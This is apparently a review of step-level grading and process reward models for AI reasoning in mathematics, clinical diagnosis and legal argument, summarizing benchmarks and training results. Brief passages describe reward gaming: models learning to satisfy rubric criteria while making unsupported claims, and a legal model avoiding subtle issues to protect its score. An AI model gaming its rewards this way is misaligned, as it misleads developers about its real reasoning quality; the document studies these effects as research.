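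Some scores add up to the same total however the text is cut. Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *PDCR*, start from the change in the model's confidence in the known right answer:

gain = log P(answer | text through this step) − log P(answer | text before this step)

The gain for a paragraph always equals the sum of the gains for its sentences, so if sentence 2 lowers the log probability of the known answer by 1.5 and sentence 3 raises it by 1.5, the two cancel. Scoring the larger piece therefore still hides the error. The method also requires a known answer, and it measures whether the text raises the probability of that answer, which a false sentence can do by luck.

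### Grading the steps after a mistake

Uesato and colleagues marked every step after the first major mistake as wrong. This rule made more sense when models rarely noticed their mistakes. Reasoning models often go back and correct themselves, and under this rule the correction is marked wrong along with the error.

Yang and colleagues tested three PRMs on two sets of solutions, all with correct final answers. One set had no errors, and the other had errors that the model writing the solutions later corrected. The best PRM accepted 98% of the error-free solutions and 88% of the corrected ones. For the other two, the figures fell from 93% to 59% and from 79% to 27%. The test is designed to count corrected solutions as correct, so a PRM that penalizes any false sentence scores badly.

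The team then wrote two labelling rules for steps that follow an error. Under "error propagation", a step is incorrect if it builds on the error without fixing it or trying something new. Under "error cessation", a step is correct if it fixes the error or starts a new, error-free approach.

One of their examples asks which of five runners had the second-highest average speed. Briana ran 4 units of distance in 2.5 units of time, so her speed was 1.6. The model's solution has 11 steps:

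| Steps | What the model does | Two-rule labels | First-error labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Sets out the data and the method | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 5 | Gets Evelyn's speed right but gives Briana's as 0.625 | 0 | 0 |
| 6–7 | Ranks the runners and puts Carla second | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 8 | "Rechecks" by dividing 2.5 by 4, and confirms 0.625 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | Notices the mistake and corrects it to 1.6 | 1 | 0 |
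| 10–11 | Confirms the ranking and answers Briana | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Step 8 is a good test of a grader because it looks like careful checking but repeats the mistake. Step 5 shows the drawback of larger pieces, since Evelyn's correct speed gets the same failing label as Briana's wrong one.

To apply the rules at scale, the team used OpenAI's o1 as the grader and gave it the right answer to each problem. Human checkers accepted 96.3% of its labels and explanations, compared with 72.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 66.8% for GPT-4o. Grading a step by sampling continuations from it works poorly on such traces, because a model that corrects itself can reach the right answer from a false step. When two models continued the same 1,000 solutions, the resulting labels matched on only 79% of steps, and less often on longer solutions.

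The PRM trained on o1's labels judged steps better than the existing ones. Its F1 score, which combines how many steps it correctly accepts with how many it wrongly accepts, was 0.83, against 0.77 for the next best. It is less clear whether the labels after the first error caused the improvement. In a separate comparison, the team discarded those labels and retrained. Accuracy in best-of-64 selection on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, fell from 79.2% to 78.0%, then returned to 79.2% when they added enough new solutions to replace the discarded labels. On AIME problems, the full labels still scored higher than this larger set, 23.3% to 16.7%, but this is a difference of two problems out of 30. The main benefit of labeling steps after the first error seems to be getting more labels from each solution.

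The two rules also assume that a reversal means an earlier step was wrong. This isn't true of defeasible reasoning. For example, a new scan can overturn a diagnosis that was sound given the earlier evidence.

### Grading only every k-th step

Another way to reduce labelling is to keep the pieces small and grade only some of them. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, defines k-step supervision as labelling steps k, 2k, 3k and so on, along with the final outcome. The grader labels nearly every step when k is 1, and only the outcome when k is at least the length of the trace.

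The paper's main question is how many responses a developer needs in order to learn from a later grade whether an earlier step was good or bad. Suppose a good and a bad version of a step leave the work in different states, and let Δ² measure how different those states tend to be. Later steps blur the difference, because a good start and a bad start can lead to the same place. If at most a share η of the difference survives each step, then at most η^d × Δ² survives d steps. To tell the two versions apart with a total error rate of at most ε, the developer needs at least

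n ≥ (1 − ε)² ÷ (η^d × Δ²)

responses. This minimum grows exponentially with the distance to the next grade.

Emadi proves that the longest gap between checkpoints sets the minimum number of responses needed to evaluate the hardest step. If every step blurs the difference equally, the best plan is to space the checkpoints evenly by grading every k-th step, which makes the longest gap k. With η at 0.9, moving from every step to every fifth step removes about 80% of the labels and raises the minimum by only about half. Moving from every fifth step to every fiftieth multiplies the minimum by about 115. Grading only the outcome of a 100-step trace makes the minimum about 22,000 times as high as grading every fifth step.

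Checkpoints should be closer together around steps that blur the difference more than others. Emadi shows that the fewest checkpoints are needed when each is placed as far along as the number of available responses allows. In a simulation of 20-step processes with equal blurring at each step and three checkpoints, even spacing gave 40% to 47% lower worst-case error than random placement or bunching the checkpoints at either end.

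These results apply only if the grade at a checkpoint reflects the state of the work so far. A grader who checks only whether step 20 follows from step 19 learns nothing about step 3. The bound also matters less when mistakes stay visible. If a model records the wrong weight for a patient and uses it in every dose calculation, a check near the end can still reveal the mistake. The theorem is about using many responses to learn which steps tend to be good, and does not show where to look for the error in a single response.

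### A case where every division failed

Liu and colleagues tried several ways of dividing and rewarding steps, and none worked. They used the restaurant-price puzzles and a second set of problems made from chains of if-then statements. In about half of the problems, the facts don't settle the question and the model is supposed to say so. After training with outcome rewards alone on the price puzzles, all three models answered "Unknown" every time and scored exactly 50%.

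The team divided the traces at sentence ends, at line breaks and by tags. They scored the steps with a grader model, with rules that compared intermediate values with the correct ones, and with entropy-based measures. In some runs they rewarded the reasoning and the answer separately, and in others they used a weighted combination of the two rewards. They report that none of these attempts gave a useful learning signal for any of the three models on either set of problems. Even when a reward looked plausible, it was specific to one type of problem.

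This failure is striking because every step of the price puzzles has a correct value, so the team did not face the vague standards of law or medicine. The puzzles were also learnable. When the team added a correct worked solution to each group of responses during training, one of the models, Qwen-3-1.7B, reached 99.3%. The models may have failed because they started out too weak. Before training they solved fewer than 1% of the answerable price puzzles, and cutting bad solutions into smaller pieces does not produce a good one to reinforce. The paper gives no scores for the failed attempts, so readers can't tell which came closest. The models also had at most about 3 billion parameters, and larger ones might respond differently.

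### Checklists and overall ratings in medical exams

Medical educators have long argued about whether to grade performance in small pieces. In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), students perform set tasks while an examiner watches. The examiner may tick off actions on a checklist or give a global rating, an overall judgement on a scale. A checklist is a set of rubric items, so it divides the standard rather than the student's performance. As *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores* explains, a panel of experts chooses the items, but the ticks often don't show why a student did poorly. Global ratings are more open to bias.

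*Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* compared three ways of assessing 144 people: a checklist for the specific case, a scale with nine broader competencies, and a global rating. The checklist had poor reliability, and its correlation with the global rating was only 0.19, compared with 0.85 for the nine-item scale. Both formats divided the assessment into items, so the checklist's weak agreement with the global rating came from how narrow and case-specific its items were. The scale's high correlation does not prove that its ratings were accurate, because one general impression could have shaped both them and the global rating. Scores on a written knowledge test had a statistically significant correlation with the global rating (0.27) but not with the checklist (0.14).

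The order of grading can also matter. Read, Bell and colleagues (2015), in *The Use of Global Rating Scales for OSCEs in Veterinary Medicine*, had 12 raters watch videos of the same 12 students at four stations. The raters filled in the checklist before giving the global rating. Going through a list of required actions first may change the overall grade a rater gives.

Checklists could be unfair to experts who skip steps. Suppose a checklist has 20 questions to ask a patient. A student who asks all of them scores 100%, while an experienced doctor who needs only six to reach the same diagnosis scores 30%. Mahmoud (2023) reports in *A Comparison of Checklist and Domain-Based Ratings* that many studies have suggested broader ratings may indicate competence better than checklists. This could be because checklists penalise experts for skipping steps, but it could also be because checklists are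 unreliable.

*Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* found results more favourable to checklists. It tested 45 physicians on ultrasound scans of the heart. Both formats distinguished levels of expertise, but the checklist was more reliable. A possible reason given in the study is that the checklist graded each item on a five-point scale instead of the usual yes or no. The physicians were also scanning a healthy person under standard conditions, which gives an expert little reason to skip anything. An expert can take many more shortcuts when questioning a patient with an unknown illness, so a checklist that works for the scan could still under-score an expert there.

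## Steps in clinical diagnosis

Developers have graded diagnostic reasoning in four ways: by each sentence of the trace, by the duties that follow from proposing a disease, by each stage of a clinical workflow, and by changes in the probability of the right diagnosis.

### Checking each step against the literature

The simplest method, used in Med-PRM (Yun et al., 2025), keeps the written steps as they are and looks up the medicine behind each one. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang et al., 2026) describes Med-PRM as retrieving medical documents and having a model use them to judge each step. With Med-PRM, models with 8 billion parameters scored over 80% on MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions. Yun and colleagues avoided grading steps by sampling continuations because that can give sound early steps low scores.

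The evidence a grader finds depends on what it searches for. In the chest-pain case, a search for "anticoagulant heart attack" returns guidelines that support line 5, so the step passes. The grader finds the warning about aortic dissection only if it searches for dissection or for other causes of the pain. A grader that can run its own searches is more likely to find the warning than one given a fixed set of documents, but it still has to come up with the right search.

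A clinical note records what the patient said and what the doctor found and decided, so medical literature is the wrong standard for grading it. Because most of the note's sentences don't follow from one another, a PRM for notes needs a definition of a step that doesn't rely on inference. One option is to treat each recorded fact as a step and check it against the conversation or the test results. If a patient said his chest pain began an hour ago, "chest pain for two days" is a wrong step, even if it sounds plausible. The grader also needs a rubric item to catch omissions, such as the patient's high blood pressure.

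### Duties that come with a diagnosis

Cao and Chen's VeriDx system marks duties as satisfied, unresolved or violated. To decide which duties each disease creates, Cao and Chen used a language model to extract disease profiles from 2,563 guidelines and reference documents on respiratory medicine, and physicians reviewed the results. A profile lists the disease's typical findings, the findings that count against it, the diseases doctors confuse with it, the tests it calls for, and the conditions for settling on the diagnosis. For example, a model that proposes a pulmonary embolism has to address the imaging, the level of risk and the other possible causes of breathlessness.

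VeriDx then works through a response in four stages:

1. A model picks out the proposed diseases, the claims about evidence, the planned tests and any decision to stop investigating.
2. The system matches each disease to its profile by name, allowing for synonyms and small differences in spelling.
3. It compares the profile with the evidence available so far.
4. It makes limited changes to the response. It can add a disease or a test, or delay the final diagnosis, but it can remove a disease only if there is explicit evidence against it.

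Unlike sentence checking, this approach has a condition for stopping. In the chest-pain case, the system could withhold the final diagnosis until the model had addressed aortic dissection, provided the heart-attack profile listed it as a lookalike.

Cao and Chen did not train a model on these grades, so they have no comparison with outcome rewards. They tested whether the changes improved responses from GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced. On a scale from 0 to 1, its score for revising the list of possible diseases rose from 0.30 to 0.68, and its score for planning tests rose from 0.24 to 0.64. The final diagnosis improved less, from 0.60 to 0.71. Most of the improvement in the first two scores came from the profiles, since without them the scores were only 0.36 and 0.33. Profiles that specialists wrote by hand raised these two scores slightly more than the extracted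 ones did, to 0.71 and 0.66.

The two largest gains are in the parts of the response that VeriDx edits directly. The scores also came from a language model, which compared the responses with specialists' reference answers. The smaller gain in the final diagnosis is probably the better guide to how much the extra checks help.

### The stages of evidence-based medicine

Evidence-based medicine teaches doctors to work through five stages when they search the literature for an answer. *FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun et al., 2026) turns these stages into rubrics for a model that can search medical documents. A step is one turn, in which the model writes reasoning and then either searches or answers.

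| Stage | What the grader looks for | Turns it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | A clear clinical question | The first turn |
| Acquire | A search for relevant evidence | Every turn with a search |
| Appraise | A judgement of how well the documents support the point | Turns after a search has returned documents |
| Apply | A link between the evidence and this patient | Turns after a search has returned documents |
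| Assess | A review of the reasoning and the decision | The turn with the answer |

In one example for the third stage, the models had to identify which metal had built up in the body of a patient with neurological symptoms and coloured rings around the corneas. The trained model relied on a passage that links such rings to copper. A model without this training cited a passage listing other diseases to consider as a reason to answer "lead". Both models cited a document, so a grader who only looked for citations would have passed both.

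The team first designed 26 rubric items with clinicians. A model then graded 300 traces on every item. The team merged items whose grades were closely correlated, rewrote items that rarely applied, and removed any that more than 95% or fewer than 5% of the traces met. After three rounds 15 items remained, and a medical expert made the final edits. Removing items that nearly every trace fails makes sense for training, since they rarely separate one response from another, but it is risky for safety. "Considers dissection before giving heparin" could be removed because models hardly ever do it, and the expert would have to notice that it was gone.

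The team compared four versions of two small Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. All four versions could search. The scores are average accuracy on seven sets of medical questions.

| Training | 1.7B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6 | 52.5 |
| Outcome rewards | 41.0 | 56.5 |
| Outcome rewards plus one rubric grade for the whole response | 41.5 | 56.8 |
| Outcome rewards plus rubric grades for each step | 47.8 | 61.2 |

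The third row separates the effect of the rubrics from the effect of grading each step. Giving the whole response a single rubric grade barely improved on outcome rewards alone. With a single grade, an early search gets credit or blame for how well the model used the evidence several turns later.

More than half of the 4B model's gain over outcome rewards came from MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculations, where accuracy rose from 39.0% to 56.5%. On the other six tests the average gain was about 2.5 points, and on one of them, a set of health questions, accuracy fell from 66.1% to 63.5%. Step grades also had a smaller advantage over outcome rewards when the models had first learned to imitate correct traces from DeepSeek-R1, adding 1.1 points for the smaller model and 2.1 for the larger one.

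Rubric scores also rose, but the models had trained on those rubrics, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may learn to satisfy the criteria while still making unsupported claims. Scores stayed low for the last stage, in which the model reviews its decision. The trained 4B model scored 19.1 out of 100 on this stage, compared with 90.4 for asking a clear question, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 14.6 on the review. In the chest-pain case, the review is the last stage at which the model could have considered dissection.

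### Scoring steps by the probability of the right diagnosis

*C-MIG* (Miao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) grades steps without written criteria. Its model searches for documents, summarises what it finds, repeats this up to three times and then names a disease. A second model grades each search or summary by how much it raises the log probability of the known answer. Yoon and colleagues use the same kind of gain, but *C-MIG* averages it over the tokens of the diagnosis. If a summary raises the probability of a one-token diagnosis from 10% to 30%, the gain is log 3, or about 1.1.

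A program that looks for the exact words "allergic rhinitis" gives no credit to a step about "allergic sinusitis", though the two are closely related. Grading with a probability avoids this problem because the probability can rise for either term.

A summary earns a reward if its gain is positive and at least as high as the median positive gain in the batch. Searches can earn a reward only from the second round on, so a model that finds everything in one search can't earn the search reward. A search's gain must also be larger than the previous round's. If the first documents bring a gain of 1.0 and the second a further 0.5, the second search earns nothing, even though it helped.

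The second model, which scores the steps, doesn't change during training. When Miao and colleagues had the model in training score its own steps instead, average performance fell from 24.72 to 21.26. Performance was similar with a general scorer of 3 billion parameters (24.72) and a medical one of 32 billion (25.16). They take this as a sign that the scorer needs no medical expertise, since it only has to estimate whether some text makes a given diagnosis more likely.

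That is also a weakness, because a scorer with little medical knowledge may reward a false summary that points toward the reference diagnosis. The method could also undervalue safety checks. If the reference diagnosis is a heart attack and the model looks up how to rule out aortic dissection, the search could protect the patient but barely change the probability of "heart attack".

Search-R1, the outcome-reward baseline, rewards only an exact match with the reference diagnosis. The scores below average exact-match accuracy and a score based on ICD-10, the international classification of diseases, over four test sets. With a 3-billion-parameter model, C-MIG scored 24.72 and Search-R1 scored 19.60. With a 7-billion-parameter model, they scored 27.14 and 23.33. Part of the gain could come from summarising documents, which Search-R1 doesn't do. AutoRefine, a baseline that summarises and gets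 a simple reward when the exact diagnosis appears, scored 20.56 with the smaller model and 23.73 with the larger. C-MIG grades individual steps but adds all its rewards into one number for the whole response, so the training update is not specific to each step.

### How MedPRMBench tests graders

Zheng and colleagues built MedPRMBench to test whether a grader can recognise a bad step, which a developer needs to know before using its step grades. The benchmark has 6,500 test questions from seven medical datasets. Each question comes with a correct solution and a corrupted copy, and together the solutions have 113,910 step labels. Another 6,870 questions are for training.

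One of the seven datasets includes reasoning that experts wrote. For the other six, the team had models write solutions until one reached the right answer, then turned that solution into an evidence graph:

1. Three models each break the solution into short statements, such as "posterior shoulder dislocation causes backward movement of the humeral head" (the top of the upper arm bone).
2. A program keeps a statement if at least two of the models produced it in nearly the same form.
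3. The program joins the statements into a graph, finds the point closest in meaning to the answer and follows the links from there. It removes any shortcut that skips over intermediate points.
4. A model checks that the remaining graph is enough to reach the answer and adds supporting statements if it isn't.
5. The team's system marks which points are critical to safety and which are prerequisites for others, then writes the graph out again as numbered steps.

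For a question about which bone breaks most often in this kind of dislocation, the models produced 36 statements, of which 10 were kept. The graph allows a chosen target, such as a prerequisite, to be damaged deliberately, but it also makes the steps tidier than those in an ordinary trace. The expert-written solutions keep their original numbered steps and do not use the graph, though they receive the same safety and prerequisite marks.

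Models then inserted 14 types of error. The table gives an example of each type and the share of those errors that the team's own PRM caught after training.

| Error | Example | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Missing prerequisite | Recommends a scan with contrast dye without checking kidney function | 53.4% |
| Wrong or outdated evidence | Relies on obsolete diagnostic criteria | 67.2% |
| Missing safety check | Doesn't rule out aortic dissection in sudden chest pain | 68.8% |
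| Contradiction between steps | States that there is no fever, then blames a high fever for dehydration | 71.3% |
| Mistake about time | Recommends a clot-dissolving drug too late after a stroke | 73.6% |
| Ignoring the patient's circumstances | Gives a child an adult dose | 81.0% |
| Too few diseases considered | Considers only heart disease in sudden chest pain | 84.9% |
| Overconfident contradiction of the case | Calls a high potassium result "completely normal" | 86.3% |
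| Invented information | Reports a normal kidney test that the case doesn't mention | 86.4% |
| Circular reasoning | Explains hypertension by high blood pressure | 91.5% |
| Unnecessary step | Orders an MRI for obvious appendicitis | 94.6% |
| Distraction by irrelevant details | Diagnoses an occupational disease from an irrelevant job history | 95.5% |
| Dismissing valid alternatives | Insists on one cancer treatment when guidelines support two | 96.8% |
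| Wrong calculation | Confuses milligrams with micrograms | 97.5% |

The error types overlap. Leaving out dissection in a patient with chest pain counts as both a missing safety check and too few diseases considered. The PRM caught 68.8% of one type and 84.9% of the other, so how well a grader seems to handle this omission depends partly on how someone labeled it.

Each corrupted solution is also graded as minor, moderate, major or critical in severity. A rule assigns the grade based on how much of the solution the error disrupts and how critical the affected step is. It puts 97.3% of the test errors in the top two grades, so the grades do little to distinguish serious errors from slight ones. Doctors did not rate how much harm the errors would cause.

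### What the doctors agreed on

Eighty-six physicians from top-ranked Chinese hospitals reviewed the labels. One doctor judged each solution and its proposed error labels, and a different doctor checked the result in nearly every case. They found errors in the original reasoning in 12.2% of records, with rates of 17.7% for the expert-written reasoning and 5.3% for the models' reasoning.

Two doctors independently labeled each of 1,000 corrupted solutions. They agreed on 84.7% of 5,763 steps, with a kappa of 0.69. Those two figures imply that they would have agreed on about half the steps by chance.

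Two features of the process probably make the labels look more certain than they are. Both doctors started from the same proposed labels, which stood unless a doctor changed them, so some of the agreement may come from accepting the same suggestion. The team also asked three language models to vote on the doctors' corrections and dropped a question if fewer than two supported a correction, which removed 1,600 of 14,981 questions. The final benchmark therefore leaves out many cases where doctors and models disagreed, and those may be the hardest to grade.

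The review still improved training. Across three runs, a PRM trained on the doctors' labels caught 76.7% of wrong steps, compared with 70.1% for one trained on the unreviewed labels. It flagged at least one step in 2.1% of correct solutions, compared with 5.6% for the other model.

### How well graders found the errors

The benchmark's main score is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding wrong steps and one for recognising correct ones. GPT-5.4 scored 75.4%, the highest of the 20 models that graded from a prompt alone. The team's PRM, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on the other 6,870 questions, scored 86.6%. The percentages of wrong and correct steps below come from the corrupted solutions.

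| Grader | Wrong steps caught | Correct steps accepted | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained PRM | 75.7% | 95.2% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 74.3% | 75.4% |
| Med-PRM | 83.8% | 39.9% | 56.1% |
| Meditron3-8B | 9.7% | 96.4% | 46.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 85.7% | 15.9% | 39.0% |

GPT-5.4 caught slightly more errors than the trained PRM but scored lower because it rejected about a quarter of the correct steps. A hospital that wanted to catch as many errors as possible and had doctors to review the false alarms might prefer GPT-5.4. A developer using the grades as rewards would have more reason to worry about penalizing correct steps. Med-PRM may have been at a disadvantage because it was run in the same format as the team's own PRM, which takes only the question and the solution. It may therefore have lacked the retrieved documents it was built to use.

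The PRM was trained on errors that the same process had inserted, and two further tests raise doubts about what it learned. First, the team gave a simple word-frequency classifier single steps without the question or surrounding text. It scored 67.6% on a matched sample, so the wording of a step partly predicts its label. The team then replaced each question with one about something else but kept the solution. The PRM gave 96.7% of the steps the same label as before, and 96.6% even among steps whose error was ignoring the patient's circumstances. The team cautions that this does not measure accuracy, because the original labels no longer apply once the question has changed. Still, a grader that relied heavily on the patient's details should have changed more of its labels.

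PRMs trained on mathematics did much worse. The best one that Zheng and colleagues could run reliably caught 31.7% of the wrong steps.

Finding inserted errors also didn't make the PRM good at choosing answers. In five of six comparisons, having it pick the best of 64 solutions to a medical exam question worked less well than taking the most common answer. Weighting each solution's vote by its PRM score helped in all six, by 0.2 to 1.1 points, though only the largest gain was statistically significant.

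### Errors that leave no step behind

The trained PRM caught almost every wrong calculation but only about half of the missing prerequisites. A wrong calculation appears in the text, whereas the steps that remain when a prerequisite is missing may all be true. Catching the omission requires knowing what should have come before them and whether this case called for it. Missing safety checks are hard to catch for the same reason. Catching wrong or outdated evidence requires knowledge of the current facts, which a small model may lack.

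When a check is missing, MedPRMBench puts the error label on the step that goes ahead without it, which in the chest-pain case would be line 6. In one example, a woman needs a scan with contrast dye and had her last kidney test three months ago. The original solution repeats the kidney test and asks about earlier reactions to the dye before going ahead. In the corrupted version, step 2 gets the error label because it states that she has no known allergies and that the dye is safe, then proceeds to the scan.

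A program finds the labels by comparing the corrupted solution with the original and marking every step that is new or reworded. Doctors then review the marks. The program throws out any example in which no remaining step has changed, so the benchmark would never include a solution with one step deleted and the others left unchanged. The omissions that do get in have left some trace, such as a sentence that calls the dye safe. Real responses that never mention the check could be harder to catch, and 53.4% may be too optimistic for them.

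Training on examples of an error helped PRMs catch it. The team trained PRMs with and without the solutions that contained a particular error, keeping the amount of training data the same. Including solutions with missing safety checks raised the detection rate for that error by 20.2 points, and including those with missing prerequisites raised the rate for that error by 7.4. False alarms on correct solutions also rose, by 1.6 and 1.3 points respectively. The main score barely changed in either case, so a developer watching only that score would hardly have noticed the improvement.

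### Exam questions and real patients

Almost all of these results come from exam-style questions. An exam question puts the relevant findings in one paragraph and usually offers a list of answers, whereas a doctor has to decide what to ask, which tests to order and when to stop.

Models score much higher when they can choose from a list of answers. GPT-5.2 chose the right option on 60.7% of MedQA questions in tests by Zheng and colleagues. When Miao and colleagues used MedQA questions rewritten without options, it gave the exact reference diagnosis 12.0% of the time. The two groups didn't use identical sets of questions. Exact matching also counts synonyms as wrong, so the real gap is smaller than the difference between these figures.

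VeriDx is closer to clinical practice. Cao and Chen tested models on 188 difficult respiratory cases from real patients, releasing the information in stages. The model sees the first symptoms, lists possible diseases and orders tests. It then gets results only for the tests it ordered, and revises its list before receiving later evidence. GPT-5.5's final diagnoses had an accuracy of 0.30. When specialists supplied the first list and the first set of tests, accuracy rose to 0.36. When they also supplied the second list and set of tests, it rose to 0.88.

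Most of the difficulty therefore seems to lie in the middle of the case, where the model has to revise its list of possible diagnoses and choose further tests. But some of the jump to 0.88 occurs because the specialists' second list has already narrowed the possibilities, and because the tests they chose probably gave the model results from tests it would not have selected.

Qwen2.5-14B is much smaller and older than GPT-5.5, but its accuracy on its own was 0.56, well above GPT-5.5's. Their recall was nearly the same, at 0.62 and 0.64, so GPT-5.5 may have lost points by naming too many diseases. Cao and Chen report that models often let their list of possible diseases grow and fail to shorten it when new evidence arrives. A multiple-choice exam can't reveal this problem, because the model has to pick one answer. The models trained with FaithMed and C-MIG have so far answered only questions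 that give all the clinical details at the start, and neither team has tested whether training on step grades helps a model learn which test to order next.

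## Steps in legal argument

Lawyers already have names for the parts of a legal argument. Law students learn to answer a problem in four parts, known as IRAC: issue, rule, application and conclusion. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MASLegalBench*, give the example of a filing deadline that falls on a Sunday. With an invented rule added, the full answer could be:

- **Issue:** The deadline fell on a Sunday. Is a filing on Monday in time?
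- **Rule:** A deadline that falls on a weekend moves to the next working day.
- **Application:** Sunday is part of the weekend, and this Monday was an ordinary working day.
- **Conclusion:** The filing was in time.

The application is the core of the answer, because it explains why the rule does or doesn't fit the facts. The rule is Toulmin's warrant. IRAC requires the writer to state it, so a grader doesn't have to guess it.

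A program can easily check whether the expected parts of a legal argument are present, but this check reveals little about their quality. *JPO* (2026) rewards a model for including four expected stages of reasoning and, up to a limit, for the length of each. A long passage about the wrong statute would earn this reward. The method separately rewards consistency between neighbouring stages, such as whether the cited statute supports the charge, but a trace that uses the wrong statute throughout could also score well on consistency.

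IRAC also doesn't specify how many issues a case has. In many disputes, this depends on the elements of a claim, the points a party must prove to win. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) describes a Korean case in which a company in debt paid off only one of its creditors. Under the Korean Civil Act, another creditor can ask the court to cancel such a deal if the debtor made a transaction involving property, the transaction harmed the creditor, and the debtor knew it would. This doesn't apply if the person who benefited didn't know about the harm.

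The elements of a legal claim make convenient steps because the law fixes them before anyone reads the response. But averaging the step scores can mislead. A creditor who proves only two of a claim's three elements loses the case, so a response that gets the third one wrong may be useless even though most of its steps are right.

### How a judgment becomes a tree of issues

Lee and colleagues used this structure to build LEGIT, a set of 24,406 civil and administrative judgments from Korean district courts. A model receives the facts and the plaintiff's demand, and has to predict the court's final order and explain its reasoning. The team prepared each case in four stages:

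1. A program discards cases that probably turned on the judge's discretion.
2. Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash collects the facts from the whole judgment and writes them up as a description of the case.
3. The same model arranges the issues in a tree. Each issue consists of a party's argument and the court's conclusion about it. The model then goes over the tree again to fix mistakes.
4. Each issue becomes a rubric item. A grader decides whether the response raises the issue and, if so, whether it reaches the court's conclusion.

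The team corrected the 300 test cases by hand but left the 24,106 training cases as the model had produced them. They inspected 50 of the training cases and found one that was unanswerable from the facts given and three that were only partly answerable.

In one case, the beneficiaries of an insurance policy sued the insurer for payment after a death. The main branch of the tree looks roughly like this:

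- The insurer must pay the beneficiaries.
  - The policy covers the death as an accident.
    - The event was sudden.
    - The event was fortuitous, meaning that it happened by chance.
    - The event was external, meaning that something outside the body caused the death.

The court dismissed the claim. OpenAI's o3 got the last issue wrong. It relied on a paramedic's report and concluded that the person had choked, which would be an external cause. But the person had previously fainted several times after drinking, which suggested an existing medical condition. Lee and colleagues call this a deduction error. A smaller model, EXAONE-3.5-7.8B, never listed the three conditions and so analysed the wrong questions, which they call a decomposition error.

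Across the test cases, models were much less likely to decide an issue correctly if they had missed all the issues below it in the tree or got one of them wrong. Wrong answers reduced accuracy more than omissions did.

### Scoring a response

The LEGIT score runs from 0 to 10. If N is the number of issues below the top of the tree, then

score = 5 (if the final order is correct) + 2 × (issues raised ÷ N) + 3 × (issues raised and decided correctly ÷ N)

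Suppose the insurance tree has only the four lower issues shown above, and the court found that the event was sudden and fortuitous but not external. One response raises all four issues but wrongly concludes that the cause was external, so it also gets the policy's coverage and the final order wrong. Another predicts the dismissal but discusses only whether the policy covers the death.

| Response | Final order | Issues raised | Issues correct | Score |
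|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises all four issues, wrong about the cause | 0 | 2 × 4/4 = 2 | 3 × 2/4 = 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Correct order, raises one issue | 5 | 2 × 1/4 = 0.5 | 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 | 6.25 |

A lawyer preparing the case might learn more from the response that scored 3.5, since it sets out everything the beneficiaries have to prove. Half of the score is still an outcome grade. The other half comes from dividing the standard into parts, rather than the response, so a response loses no points for a false statement about something the court never discussed.

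To test the rubrics, Lee and colleagues split seven licensed Korean lawyers into two groups and had both grade the same responses to 44 cases, with 300 issues in all. The two groups' scores agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87. Part of this agreement probably comes from the 5 points for the final order, which are easy to award. The lawyers judged only whether a response matched the court, so their agreement shows that the rubrics are clear but not that they capture good legal reasoning.

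The GPT and Gemini models reached an alpha of 0.62 to 0.74 with the lawyers, while the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 reached only 0.20. The team found that Gemini-2.0-Flash was too lenient, giving credit for legal concepts that were similar to the court's but not the same, even though the instructions were to be strict about pairs of terms such as ownership and possession.

The team also had the models give each response a single rating from 0 to 10. The models could read the full judgment and had descriptions of what a 0, 3, 7 and 10 meant, but every pair of models agreed less on these ratings than on the LEGIT scores. No lawyers took part in this comparison, so it shows only that the issue rubrics make model graders more consistent with one another, and the graders could be agreeing on the same mistakes.

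### Training on the issues

Lee and colleagues then trained Gemma-3-4B with reinforcement learning, using either the LEGIT score or the final order alone as the reward. A larger Gemma model graded the responses during training, and Gemini-2.0-Flash graded them in the test.

| Model | LEGIT score |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B before training | 4.02 |
| Trained on the final order alone | 4.31 |
| Trained on the LEGIT score | 4.77 |
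| Gemma-3-27B, without this training | 4.82 |

The test score includes points for issues, which gives an advantage to the model trained on them. Comparing only the final orders is fairer, and the model trained on the LEGIT score also did better on that measure than the model rewarded only for the final order. This may be because of the training method, GRPO. If all eight sampled responses to a case predict the wrong order, a reward based on the order gives them the same score, whereas points for issues can still distinguish them.

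The model trained on the LEGIT score decided more issues correctly but raised fewer of them. Raising an issue never lowers the score directly, but Lee and colleagues suggest that the model learned to avoid subtle issues because a mistake on one can lead to the wrong final order. In a case with seven lower issues, raising one more earns 2/7 of a point, or about 0.29. If raising it and getting it wrong makes the correct order 10 percentage points less likely, the expected loss is 0.5 points. A lawyer would want to know about these uncertain issues because the other side may raise them. Giving the untrained model relevant statutes and precedents improved both coverage and correctness, so the team suggests combining this method with training.

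The experiment is weak evidence that grading steps works better than grading outcomes. The team trained each version only once, so some of the difference could be chance. The LEGIT reward also used much more information, because it drew on the court's conclusion about every issue and the other reward used only one fact about each case. A fairer test would give both versions the same labels and change only how the reward used them. The LEGIT reward was also one number for the whole response, like the single rubric grade that barely helped in *FaithMed*. The two experiments therefore give conflicting evidence on whether a detailed rubric helps when it isn't tied to particular steps.

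### Cases that turn on discretion

LEGIT leaves out criminal cases and any judgment containing terms such as "compensation for damages", "negligence rate" or "pain and suffering". In these cases the judge can often choose from a range, such as a prison sentence between six months and two years, and no rule determines a single correct figure. The filter makes grading less ambiguous, but it removes much of the legal work that involves weighing competing considerations.

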